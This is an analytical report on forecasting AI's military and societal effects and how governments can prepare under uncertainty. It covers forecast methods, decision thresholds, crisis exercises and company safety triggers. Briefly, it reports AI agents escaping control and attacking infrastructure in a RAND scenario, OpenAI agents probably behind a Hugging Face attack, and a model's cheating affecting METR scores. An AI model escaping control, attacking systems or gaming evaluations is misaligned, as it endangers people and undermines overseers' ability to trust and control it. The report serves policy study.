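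Sarma and colleagues know of no model that uses tested numbers to predict social change from technical capability. They propose collecting adoption rates, measuring productivity with proper experiments and bringing in economists. The military equivalent would be a database that records when each new system was first demonstrated, approved, purchased, delivered to a unit and used in combat. Forecasters could use it to backtest their methods, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs, and to better estimate the probability of each step from demonstration to fielding.

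Forecasting effects on war requires other data, such as records of past combat. Connable uses a new Ground Combat Database to show how a long record of cases can inform decisions about what to buy. His book covers more than 400 ground combat cases from around the world, according to Georgetown University Press' *A challenge to common assumptions about the future of land warfare*. He found that ground combat changed gradually from the Second World War to the early 2020s, and that tanks, artillery and infantry remained central.

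This is a useful base rate for claims that a new weapon will transform land war. *Ben Connable, Ground Combat*, Modern War Institute's review of the book, says that experience and fear bias people's predictions of future wars, and the base rate offers a check on that bias. Forecasters can use Connable's data to judge how strong the evidence for a revolution should be, but not to predict whether one is coming, because few of those battles involved much AI and forecasters who rely on the past will be late to recognise a real break with it.

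### Laboratory and classified data

Public data arrive late. METR found the clearest signs of acceleration at Anthropic in models the company had not released. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to record how many experiments AI agents run and for how long, how much code the agents write, how often they fail and which research problems people give them. Companies could keep the figures private at first but store them in a common format so regulators or trusted evaluators could combine them later.

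No company has much reason to be the first to share its figures, since they could help competitors or attract regulation. Sarma and colleagues suggest industry agreements or government help with sharing. Outsiders would also need to audit how the figures are defined. For example, the share of code that AI writes can rise because the AI is better or because it writes longer programs.

A defence ministry could let cleared forecasters answer classified questions and have a separate office score their forecasts. The ministry would publish only the number of questions, the average Brier score and a calibration table. If events given an 80% chance happened only half the time, outsiders would learn that the forecasters were overconfident without learning what the questions were about.

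### One forecast from start to finish

The CCA, the US Air Force's uncrewed combat jet, can serve as an example. A question opening in January 2027 might read:

> On 31 December 2028, will at least one operational US Air Force squadron have ten or more CCAs with their mission autonomy software installed? Test and training units do not count. The question resolves according to GAO's annual weapons assessment for 2029. If the assessment gives no figure, three judges chosen before the question opens will decide from public documents.

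This question is about fielding, and it requires installed software because airframes could arrive before the AI meant to fly them. If GAO gives no figure, the question goes to named judges instead of being voided. The Air Force would probably be quicker to announce a success than a delay, so voiding would remove more "no" answers than "yes" answers and distort the scores.

The next step is to make several estimates by different methods. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

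- **Base rate: 10%.** The forecaster looks up 20 earlier aircraft programmes and finds that two put ten aircraft into an operational squadron within 30 months of the first production order. For the CCA, that order came in June 2026.
- **Trend: 30%.** The CCA has moved faster than most programmes, with ten months from first flight to production order. The forecaster simulates the remaining steps at a similar pace, with random delays, and 30% of the simulations meet the deadline.
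- **Experts: 50%.** This is the median answer from a panel of people who know the programme.

A common way to combine probabilities is to average their log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Estimate | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| Trend | 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Experts | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
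| Average of the log-odds | 27% | 0.36 | −1.01 |

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, so odds of about 0.36 become a probability of about 27%. A plain average of the probabilities would give 30%.

The two methods differ much more when someone is very confident. For estimates of 0.1% and 50%, the plain average is 25% but the log-odds method gives 3%. The lower figure is an improvement only if the confident forecaster has good reasons. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, guards against unfounded confidence by removing extreme answers before averaging the log-odds, as Sarma and colleagues describe. Using this method in January 2023, the team estimated a chance of about 28% that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2030.

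Equal weights are only a starting point. Doubling the weight of the base rate lowers the CCA forecast to 21%, and doubling the weight of the experts raises it to 32%. Once enough questions of this kind have resolved, forecasters should use past scores to choose the weights.

Now suppose that in October 2027 the Air Force names the first operational squadron and says its crews have begun training. The forecaster judged beforehand that there would be a 60% chance of such an announcement by then if the squadron was going to have its ten aircraft on time, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The evidence is therefore three times likelier if the event is coming. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by three:

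0.36 × 3 = 1.09, and 1.09/2.09 = 52%

The same judgement determines how to update the forecast if no announcement comes. The chance of no announcement would be 40% if the aircraft were on schedule and 80% if they weren't, so the odds that they are on schedule halve and the forecast falls to 15%. Writing down these numbers in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news.

The most common mistake at this point is to count evidence twice. If a newspaper repeats the announcement a week later, multiplying by three again would raise the forecast to 77% even though nothing new has happened. Similarly, if the panel's members already knew that an announcement was planned, their 50% included part of the evidence, and the forecaster should multiply by less than three.

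The forecaster records both the 27% and the 52%, with their dates. If the squadron has its aircraft on time, the two forecasts score 0.54 and 0.23, so the update improved the forecast. If it doesn't, they score 0.07 and 0.27, so the update made the forecast worse. Scoring a few dozen similar forecasts can show whether the updates usually help and which of the three estimates deserves more weight.

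### Forecasts that depend on a decision

An official who hears that the chance is 27% still doesn't know whether anything could change it. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, and they recommend asking how the forecast would change under different policies.

For the CCA, forecasters could give one probability assuming Congress funds the programme in full and another assuming it cuts the budget. Suppose these are 35% and 15%, and the chance of full funding is 60%. These numbers are consistent with the overall forecast of 27%, because 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 15% = 27%. If they weren't, the forecaster would have to revise at least one of the four numbers.

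Part of the gap of 20 percentage points may reflect the programme's health rather than the effect of the money, because Congress is more likely to fund a programme that is already going well. Forecasters can reduce this problem by asking about events that depend less on the programme's progress, such as a budget deadlock that affects every programme. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because only one branch will happen and the forecast for the other can never be checked. Organisers need many pairs of these forecasts before they can judge whether a forecaster is good at making them.

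### Objections and replies

Some of these improvements would be expensive. The AI Security Institute spent five months on a single cyber test. Sarma and colleagues argue that building a forecasting system that proves unnecessary costs far less than lacking one that is needed, but they admit that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending. They also concede that if AGI comes very soon, it will overtake most of their programme. It makes sense to start with the cheapest improvements. Adding a probability, a date and a resolution criterion to existing forecasts costs almost nothing, and rebuilding a published model takes a small team. Permanent test laboratories cost much more and need a stronger justification, including evidence that officials will use the results.

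Secrecy is harder to deal with because a public forecast could reveal a weakness or draw attention to a dangerous capability. The experts consulted by Gruetzemacher and colleagues rated the importance of handling such risks at 4.17. Publishing forecasters' scores without the questions protects the content, but outsiders can't tell whether the questions were easy. An independent auditor with clearance could compare the forecasters' scores with that of a simple rule, such as always giving the base rate, and publish only the difference.

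Tournaments may also favour questions that are easy to score. A question about a benchmark result can be settled within months, but it may never be clear whether the chance of deterring an attack has improved. Forecasters could therefore become very good at answering questions that don't help ministers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest asking officials which past forecasting questions would have helped them most. Organisers could then start with a decision and choose several measurable indicators relevant to it. These indicators will still miss part of what matters, so a panel of judges should decide the outcomes of some questions, even though their verdicts will be less consistent than test scores.

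Finally, forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that it predicted progress so well that the US chip industry adopted it in its official plans. Companies then had a target to meet, which probably helped keep the trend going. A forecast that a rival will soon field a weapon could also help bring about what it predicts, if it prompts a crash programme that the rival then tries to match.

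A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance if nobody expects it, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the chance by half a point. Publishing 60% would reduce the true chance to 30%, so the forecaster would look badly calibrated even though the forecast made the attack less likely. Only a forecast of 40% would still be correct after publication, since 60 − 40/2 = 40.

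Sometimes no such number exists. If a government ignores any forecast up to 50% but takes strong measures above that, the chance of the event might be 70% without the measures and 10% with them. Any forecast up to 50% is then too low, and any higher forecast is too high. Forecasters can avoid the problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, 70% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts. Publishing them doesn't make either one wrong, and the government can use them to see what its measures would achieve. Scorers can check the forecast for whichever choice the government makes.

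## How can governments prepare on uncertain forecasts?

A government that knows what its measures would achieve still has to decide whether they are worth the cost and when to start them. A more accurate forecast sometimes changes those decisions but often does not.

### When a better forecast changes a decision

Suppose a defence costs 1 unit and completely prevents an attack that would do 20 units of damage. If the attack has probability *p*, the defence saves 20*p* units on average, so it is worth its cost when *p* is above 1/20, or 5%. In general, the threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing prevents.

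Raising the forecast from 20% to 40% doesn't change the decision, because the defence is worth building at either figure. A smaller change, from 8% to 3%, reverses it. At 3% the defence would cost 1 unit and save only 0.6 units on average, so cancelling it would save an average of 0.4 units.

Forecasters can therefore become much more accurate without becoming more useful. The table shows two forecasters who each used to give every case the same probability, then learned to give half the cases a lower probability and the rest a higher one. Both are perfectly calibrated before and after the change.

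| Old forecast | New forecasts | Improvement in average Brier score | Saved by better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% or 40% | 0.01 | nothing |
| 8% | 3% or 13% | 0.0025 | 0.2 units per case |

The first forecaster's Brier score improves four times as much, but the government still builds the defence every time.

Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars. He argues that forecasting the results of strategies even one percentage point more accurately would therefore be worth tens of billions. That is right if the extra accuracy prevents one such mistake in a hundred, but a one-point change in a probability saves nothing unless it crosses a threshold that changes a decision.

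The threshold is also uncertain. If the defence prevents only half the damage, the threshold rises to 10%, and a government facing an 8% risk should not build it. For a measure that costs 6 units, the threshold is 30%, so the move from 20% to 40% does change the decision. Sarma and colleagues point out that two officials who accept the same forecast can still choose differently because they weigh harms and benefits differently. If both wrote down the costs and losses they assume, they could at least see whether they disagree about those or about the forecast.

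### How early a government has to start

Suppose that a defence takes 24 months to build and that the capability it protects against doubles every four months. The capability will double six times during construction, growing 64-fold. If the defence has to be ready when AI systems can complete tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours, construction must start when their time horizon is 2.6 hours. By METR's estimates, the leading models passed that level in 2025.

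The table shows how much the capability grows during construction at this rate and at METR's two trend rates.

| Time to build | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 months | 17 times | 8 times | 3.6 times |
| 24 months | 295 times | 64 times | 13 times |

Building faster lets the government start later and makes forecast errors matter less. The fastest and slowest trends lead to results that differ by a factor of 22 over 24 months, but only by a factor of about two over six months. Shortening a project may often be easier than finding out which trend is right.

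Infrequent reviews have the same effect as slow construction. If a ministry reconsiders its plans once a year, it may have to act three doublings earlier, when the capability is at 1/512 of the dangerous level instead of 1/64. The average weapon programme takes 12 years, which at the same rate is 36 doublings, or a factor of 69 billion. Nobody can extrapolate a trend that far, so the designers have to plan without doing so.

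A planner also needs the probability that a capability will arrive in the period that affects the decision. Starting a 24-month defence project today instead of a year from now matters only if the capability arrives in the third year, because either start would be too late for an earlier arrival and soon enough for a later one. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" doesn't give the probability for that one year.

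### Planning to be wrong

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thinks defence planners rely far too much on prediction. In *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011), he argues that forecasts of national security years or decades ahead will probably be wrong, however good they look at the time, and that armed forces should design their equipment with that in mind. For example, the United States built armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union and then used them in Iraq and Afghanistan. There the Abrams tank burned more fuel than the local infrastructure could easily supply, and roadside bombs endangered tanks and especially armoured personnel carriers.

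He recommends that the Pentagon:

- decide and build faster, but leave some decisions until late in development
- set up factories that can switch to a new product, instead of only making more of an old one
- choose equipment that units can adapt to unexpected uses
- buy more equipment that is meant to last only a few years
- keep competing designs and suppliers, even if some of their work overlaps.

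The Air Force followed the first of these when it ordered airframes for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft and held a separate contest for the software. But this flexibility costs money, and spare factories and duplicate designs look like waste in a quiet decade. It is also hard to apply to a missile submarine, because one takes many years to build and has to serve for decades. And someone still has to forecast roughly what a flexible factory might need to make.

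Danzig wants planners to keep improving their predictions while preparing for them to fail. He accepts that planning for several scenarios is good practice, but warns that the real future may not be among them. In an interview for Pruet and colleagues' 2026 paper, he said that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the armed forces absorb it. If he is right, a ministry that can quickly test, buy and learn to use new software has prepared for many different forecasts.

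### Measures that pay off on any timeline

Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are worth taking no matter when powerful AI arrives from measures that depend on the timing. The first group includes technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, trend tracking and forums for international cooperation. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if powerful AI arrives soon, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs, which is suited only to a later arrival.

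An example with invented numbers shows when the forecast matters. The figures are net benefits, after costs.

| Measure | Powerful AI arrives early | Arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Team that tests AI systems | +8 | +1 |
| Strict licensing of AI developers | +12 | −5 |

The testing team is worth having on either timeline, so a government can set it up without knowing which timeline is right. Licensing has a positive expected benefit only if the chance of early arrival is above 29%, and it beats the testing team only above 60%. A government that can afford only one of the two should therefore want a better forecast if it currently puts that chance at around 60%, but needn't pay for one if it puts it at around 20%.

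Other groups have looked for such "no regrets" measures. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts from several research institutions. Most agreed that the risks grow as AI systems gain abilities, and that these risks don't depend on a single milestone called AGI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States give priority to avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and keep as many options open as possible. Under this strategy, the country would try neither to win a race to AGI nor to slow it down.

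Sarma and colleagues would also match each policy to the stage that matters for it. Governments would take security measures in response to a first demonstration, and help workers in response to measured effects on jobs. But governments need years to pass the laws and build the retraining schemes that this help requires. Support for research, computing and talent should continue whatever the forecast.

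The advice to support research continuously assumes that a government wants its country to lead in AI. Someone who thinks fast progress is the main danger would not consider more computing power a no-regrets measure.

### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are short rehearsals for officials. Ten to 16 people play members of the US National Security Council for two hours, in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn, they learn about the crisis and discuss what to advise the president. In the second, the crisis usually worsens and they advise again. Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with different groups. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

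*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a possible Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in shutting down networks. They did not think the United States could do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered and planning how to disable dangerous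 robots. Players also found they had no list of which systems to disconnect first, and doubted that the government could shut systems down selectively.

Players predictably wanted to know the attacker's identity, which the designers had left out. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises about an AI-designed virus with 119 players, who gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Players tend to ask for whatever would solve the crisis in front of them. Who plays also matters. In the four Robot Insurgency runs, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and one run had a single official.

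Findings that recur in different scenarios are better evidence. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., July 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. The officials had to rely on the company's account of the risk. Like the American players, they wanted the state to be able to examine AI systems itself.

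The Robot Insurgency scenario also proved less remote than it may have seemed. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far smaller than the one in the scenario, but it too became public before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Triggers

The European officials also wanted to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, because without such a rule they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

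Sarma and colleagues are more cautious. They recommend naming results that would make a government reconsider its assumptions, such as AI systems being able to complete software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating these results as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

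This history is weak evidence against triggers, because a milestone can't test a trigger unless a government had promised to act on it. But thresholds are hard to specify, as the multi-week software project shows. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is above two working weeks (80 hours) under one of METR's three ways of scoring the model's cheating, and below it under the other two.

A small number of test runs can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the trigger is at least five successful cyberattacks in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% has a 15% chance of setting it off by luck, and one with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of failing to set it off. With 40 attempts and a trigger of at least 18 successes, those error rates fall to about 3% and 2%.

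A workable trigger needs a named test, a set number of attempts, a scoring rule and someone to decide doubtful cases. The safest automatic consequence is a review with a deadline, because a false alarm then takes up only some officials' time. Automatic responses make more sense when they impose little burden and can be reversed, such as temporarily limiting access to a model.

Triggers also have to come early enough to leave time for the response. If a defence takes 24 months to build, starting when a model first shows the dangerous capability is too late. An early trigger can start construction, and a later one can activate measures already in place.

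### OpenAI's Critical level

AI companies' safety frameworks already contain triggers. A company tests its models for particular dangerous abilities and strengthens its protections when a model reaches a stated level, even if it hasn't released the model. OpenAI's levels for cyber capability include High and the more serious Critical. OpenAI's own accounts, including *Path to Astra*, describe how these levels came into use in 2026.

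| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Treated a launch, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time, as a precaution |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| 1 September | Named Astra its first Critical model |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to selected customers |

OpenAI acted within weeks, and it tightened its controls before it was sure that Astra had reached the level. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the threshold, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face attack.

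The release went ahead despite the Critical label, beginning two days later. A government that had expected the label to keep Astra off the market would have had 27 days from the August warning to prepare for its release. OpenAI also wrote the threshold and decided when Astra had crossed it. This dependence on a developer's judgement is what worried the European officials.

OpenAI first declared a model High about seven months before Astra became Critical. A government that started a 24-month defence project at the first declaration would have been less than a third of the way through by the second. Company thresholds can trigger quick measures, such as warning power companies or checking who has access to a model, but they come too late for slow ones.

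### The case against preparing early

Preparing for early arrival has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, and Sarma and colleagues mention several. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Rules written too soon can favour large companies that can afford to comply, concentrate power by making open models harder to release, and obstruct the use of AI for defence. They can also discourage researchers from attempting new inventions, and nobody can measure that loss.

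The 5% rule can leave out some of this cost, because it counts only one payment. If the defence costs 1 unit every year, the 5% threshold applies to the chance of an attack in each year. A yearly risk of 2% adds up to an 18% chance over ten years, which is well above 5%, but in any single year the defence costs 1 unit and saves only 0.4 on average. If a government starts paying in 2026 and the attack comes in 2050, it will have spent 24 units to prevent a loss of 20. The rule is also hard to apply to very large imagined losses. If the loss is 10,000 units, spending 1 unit is worthwhile at a probability of 0.01%, which no forecaster can tell from zero.

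Expecting AGI soon can also push countries into a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six exercises in which players learned that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Players who feared falling behind more than they feared AI wanted to hinder China or speed up American companies. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act more aggressively, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

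Sarma and colleagues reply that governments should choose measures that are useful even if the forecasts are wrong. This answers much of the objection. People who can test AI systems have work to do every year, so paying them is worthwhile even if AGI comes late. A better-protected power grid also helps against ordinary hackers and threatens nobody. But the reply doesn't cover strict licensing or a crash programme to beat a rival. These can do harm if the forecast is wrong, so governments need much stronger evidence that powerful AI is close before adopting them. If it arrives within one to four years, as the heads of some leading AI companies predict, only the quicker preparations will be finished in time.

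### Who forecasts for governments

Britain and the United States mostly assign AI testing and event forecasting to different organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, test AI. The UK institute has tried out arrangements for examining models before release. The intelligence agencies are responsible for warning about rivals and wars. Britain also has a government forecasting programme, Cosmic Bazaar, which shared questions about AI and other subjects with an American programme, according to INFER's *2023 in review*.

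The American programme no longer exists. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland and ended as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made about 201,000 forecasts, and RAND scored 298 questions. One of the last questions, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), concerned critical infrastructure in the G20 countries and closed on 1 July 2026. Seven seasons are enough to identify good forecasters, but a government loses easy access to them when a programme closes.

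Earlier American programmes had trouble getting anyone to use their results. Perry World House (2022), an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, found that efforts to make crowd forecasting a permanent part of US intelligence had failed for bureaucratic reasons, and contrasted this with Britain's success. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed national security professionals and identified three main obstacles: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers who weren't interested in probabilities, and little knowledge of forecasting platforms.

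People inside the agencies may also doubt that the forecasts are better. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that probabilities from the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market were on average 0.114 closer to the outcome than those in analysts' reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* disputes this conclusion, partly because analysts are far more accountable for their reports, which may make them more cautious.

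Governments have used forecasts in a few cases. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017), for example, describes how a State Department bureau that deals with narcotics and law enforcement used forecasting tournaments. But there is very little evidence that using forecasts leads to better decisions. One of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed said that with AI the problem is a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information, meaning that officials need to experience the technology before they take it seriously. If so, two hours in a crisis exercise may change more officials' minds than a more accurate forecast would.

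The Federation of American Scientists suggests involving officials in writing the questions, adding the forecasts to their regular briefings and reviewing afterwards how the forecasts affected decisions. An agency could test for this effect by having officials write down their decision, and the probability that would change it, before they see the forecast. It could then count how often the forecast crossed that threshold and how often the decision then changed.

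### AI-assisted warning

AI could also help governments notice an approaching crisis. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a study for an American and a British institute, found no AI system that could reliably predict when and where a conflict would break out. They did find reports of individual successes, including a company's system that reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and an American military system that predicted Taliban attacks. Two uses seemed most promising to them:

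- following signs of rising conflict risk, using more kinds of data than analysts can read
- listing possible outcomes immediately after a shock, especially in places that intelligence services usually neglect.

Wars and coups are rare, so forecasting systems have few examples to learn from, and the records of past ones are inconsistent. Many also depend on individuals' decisions, such as that of the Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that Britain and the United States first agree on common data standards, then develop a set of models to assist analysts, and finally build a simulation to run thousands of versions of a crisis. The data work is useful by itself, but the simulation is a riskier investment because a wrong assumption shared by thousands of runs will produce the same mistake in all of them.

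Forecasts of rare events also produce many false alarms. Suppose that one of 200 countries is on the verge of a war or coup in any month. A system that detects 90% of such cases, and wrongly flags 5% of the other countries, will raise about 11 alarms a month, about one of them correct. Each alarm still raises the probability that the flagged country is on the verge of a war or coup from 0.5% to about 8%. This is enough to justify a precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, such as moving a satellite or calling in more analysts, but not an expensive deployment.

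AI forecasts have improved since Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (October 2026) cites work by the Forecasting Research Institute for the claim that AI has been forecasting geopolitical events better than people. In the paper's own experiment, language models read researchers' study plans and predicted treatment effects, which are the changes that a measure causes. The study results came out only after the models' training data ended. The forecasts were good enough to suggest that they could help officials who have no experimental evidence. Officials need this kind of forecast to compare policies, but the result of an economics experiment is probably easier to predict than a rival army's reaction to a new defence.

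AI may also make some threats harder to see coming. Pruet and colleagues say a rival might make an important scientific discovery inside a data centre, where satellites and spies would see little. They suggest tracking how much AI output each country can produce and how quickly it could redirect its computing power to national purposes in an emergency.
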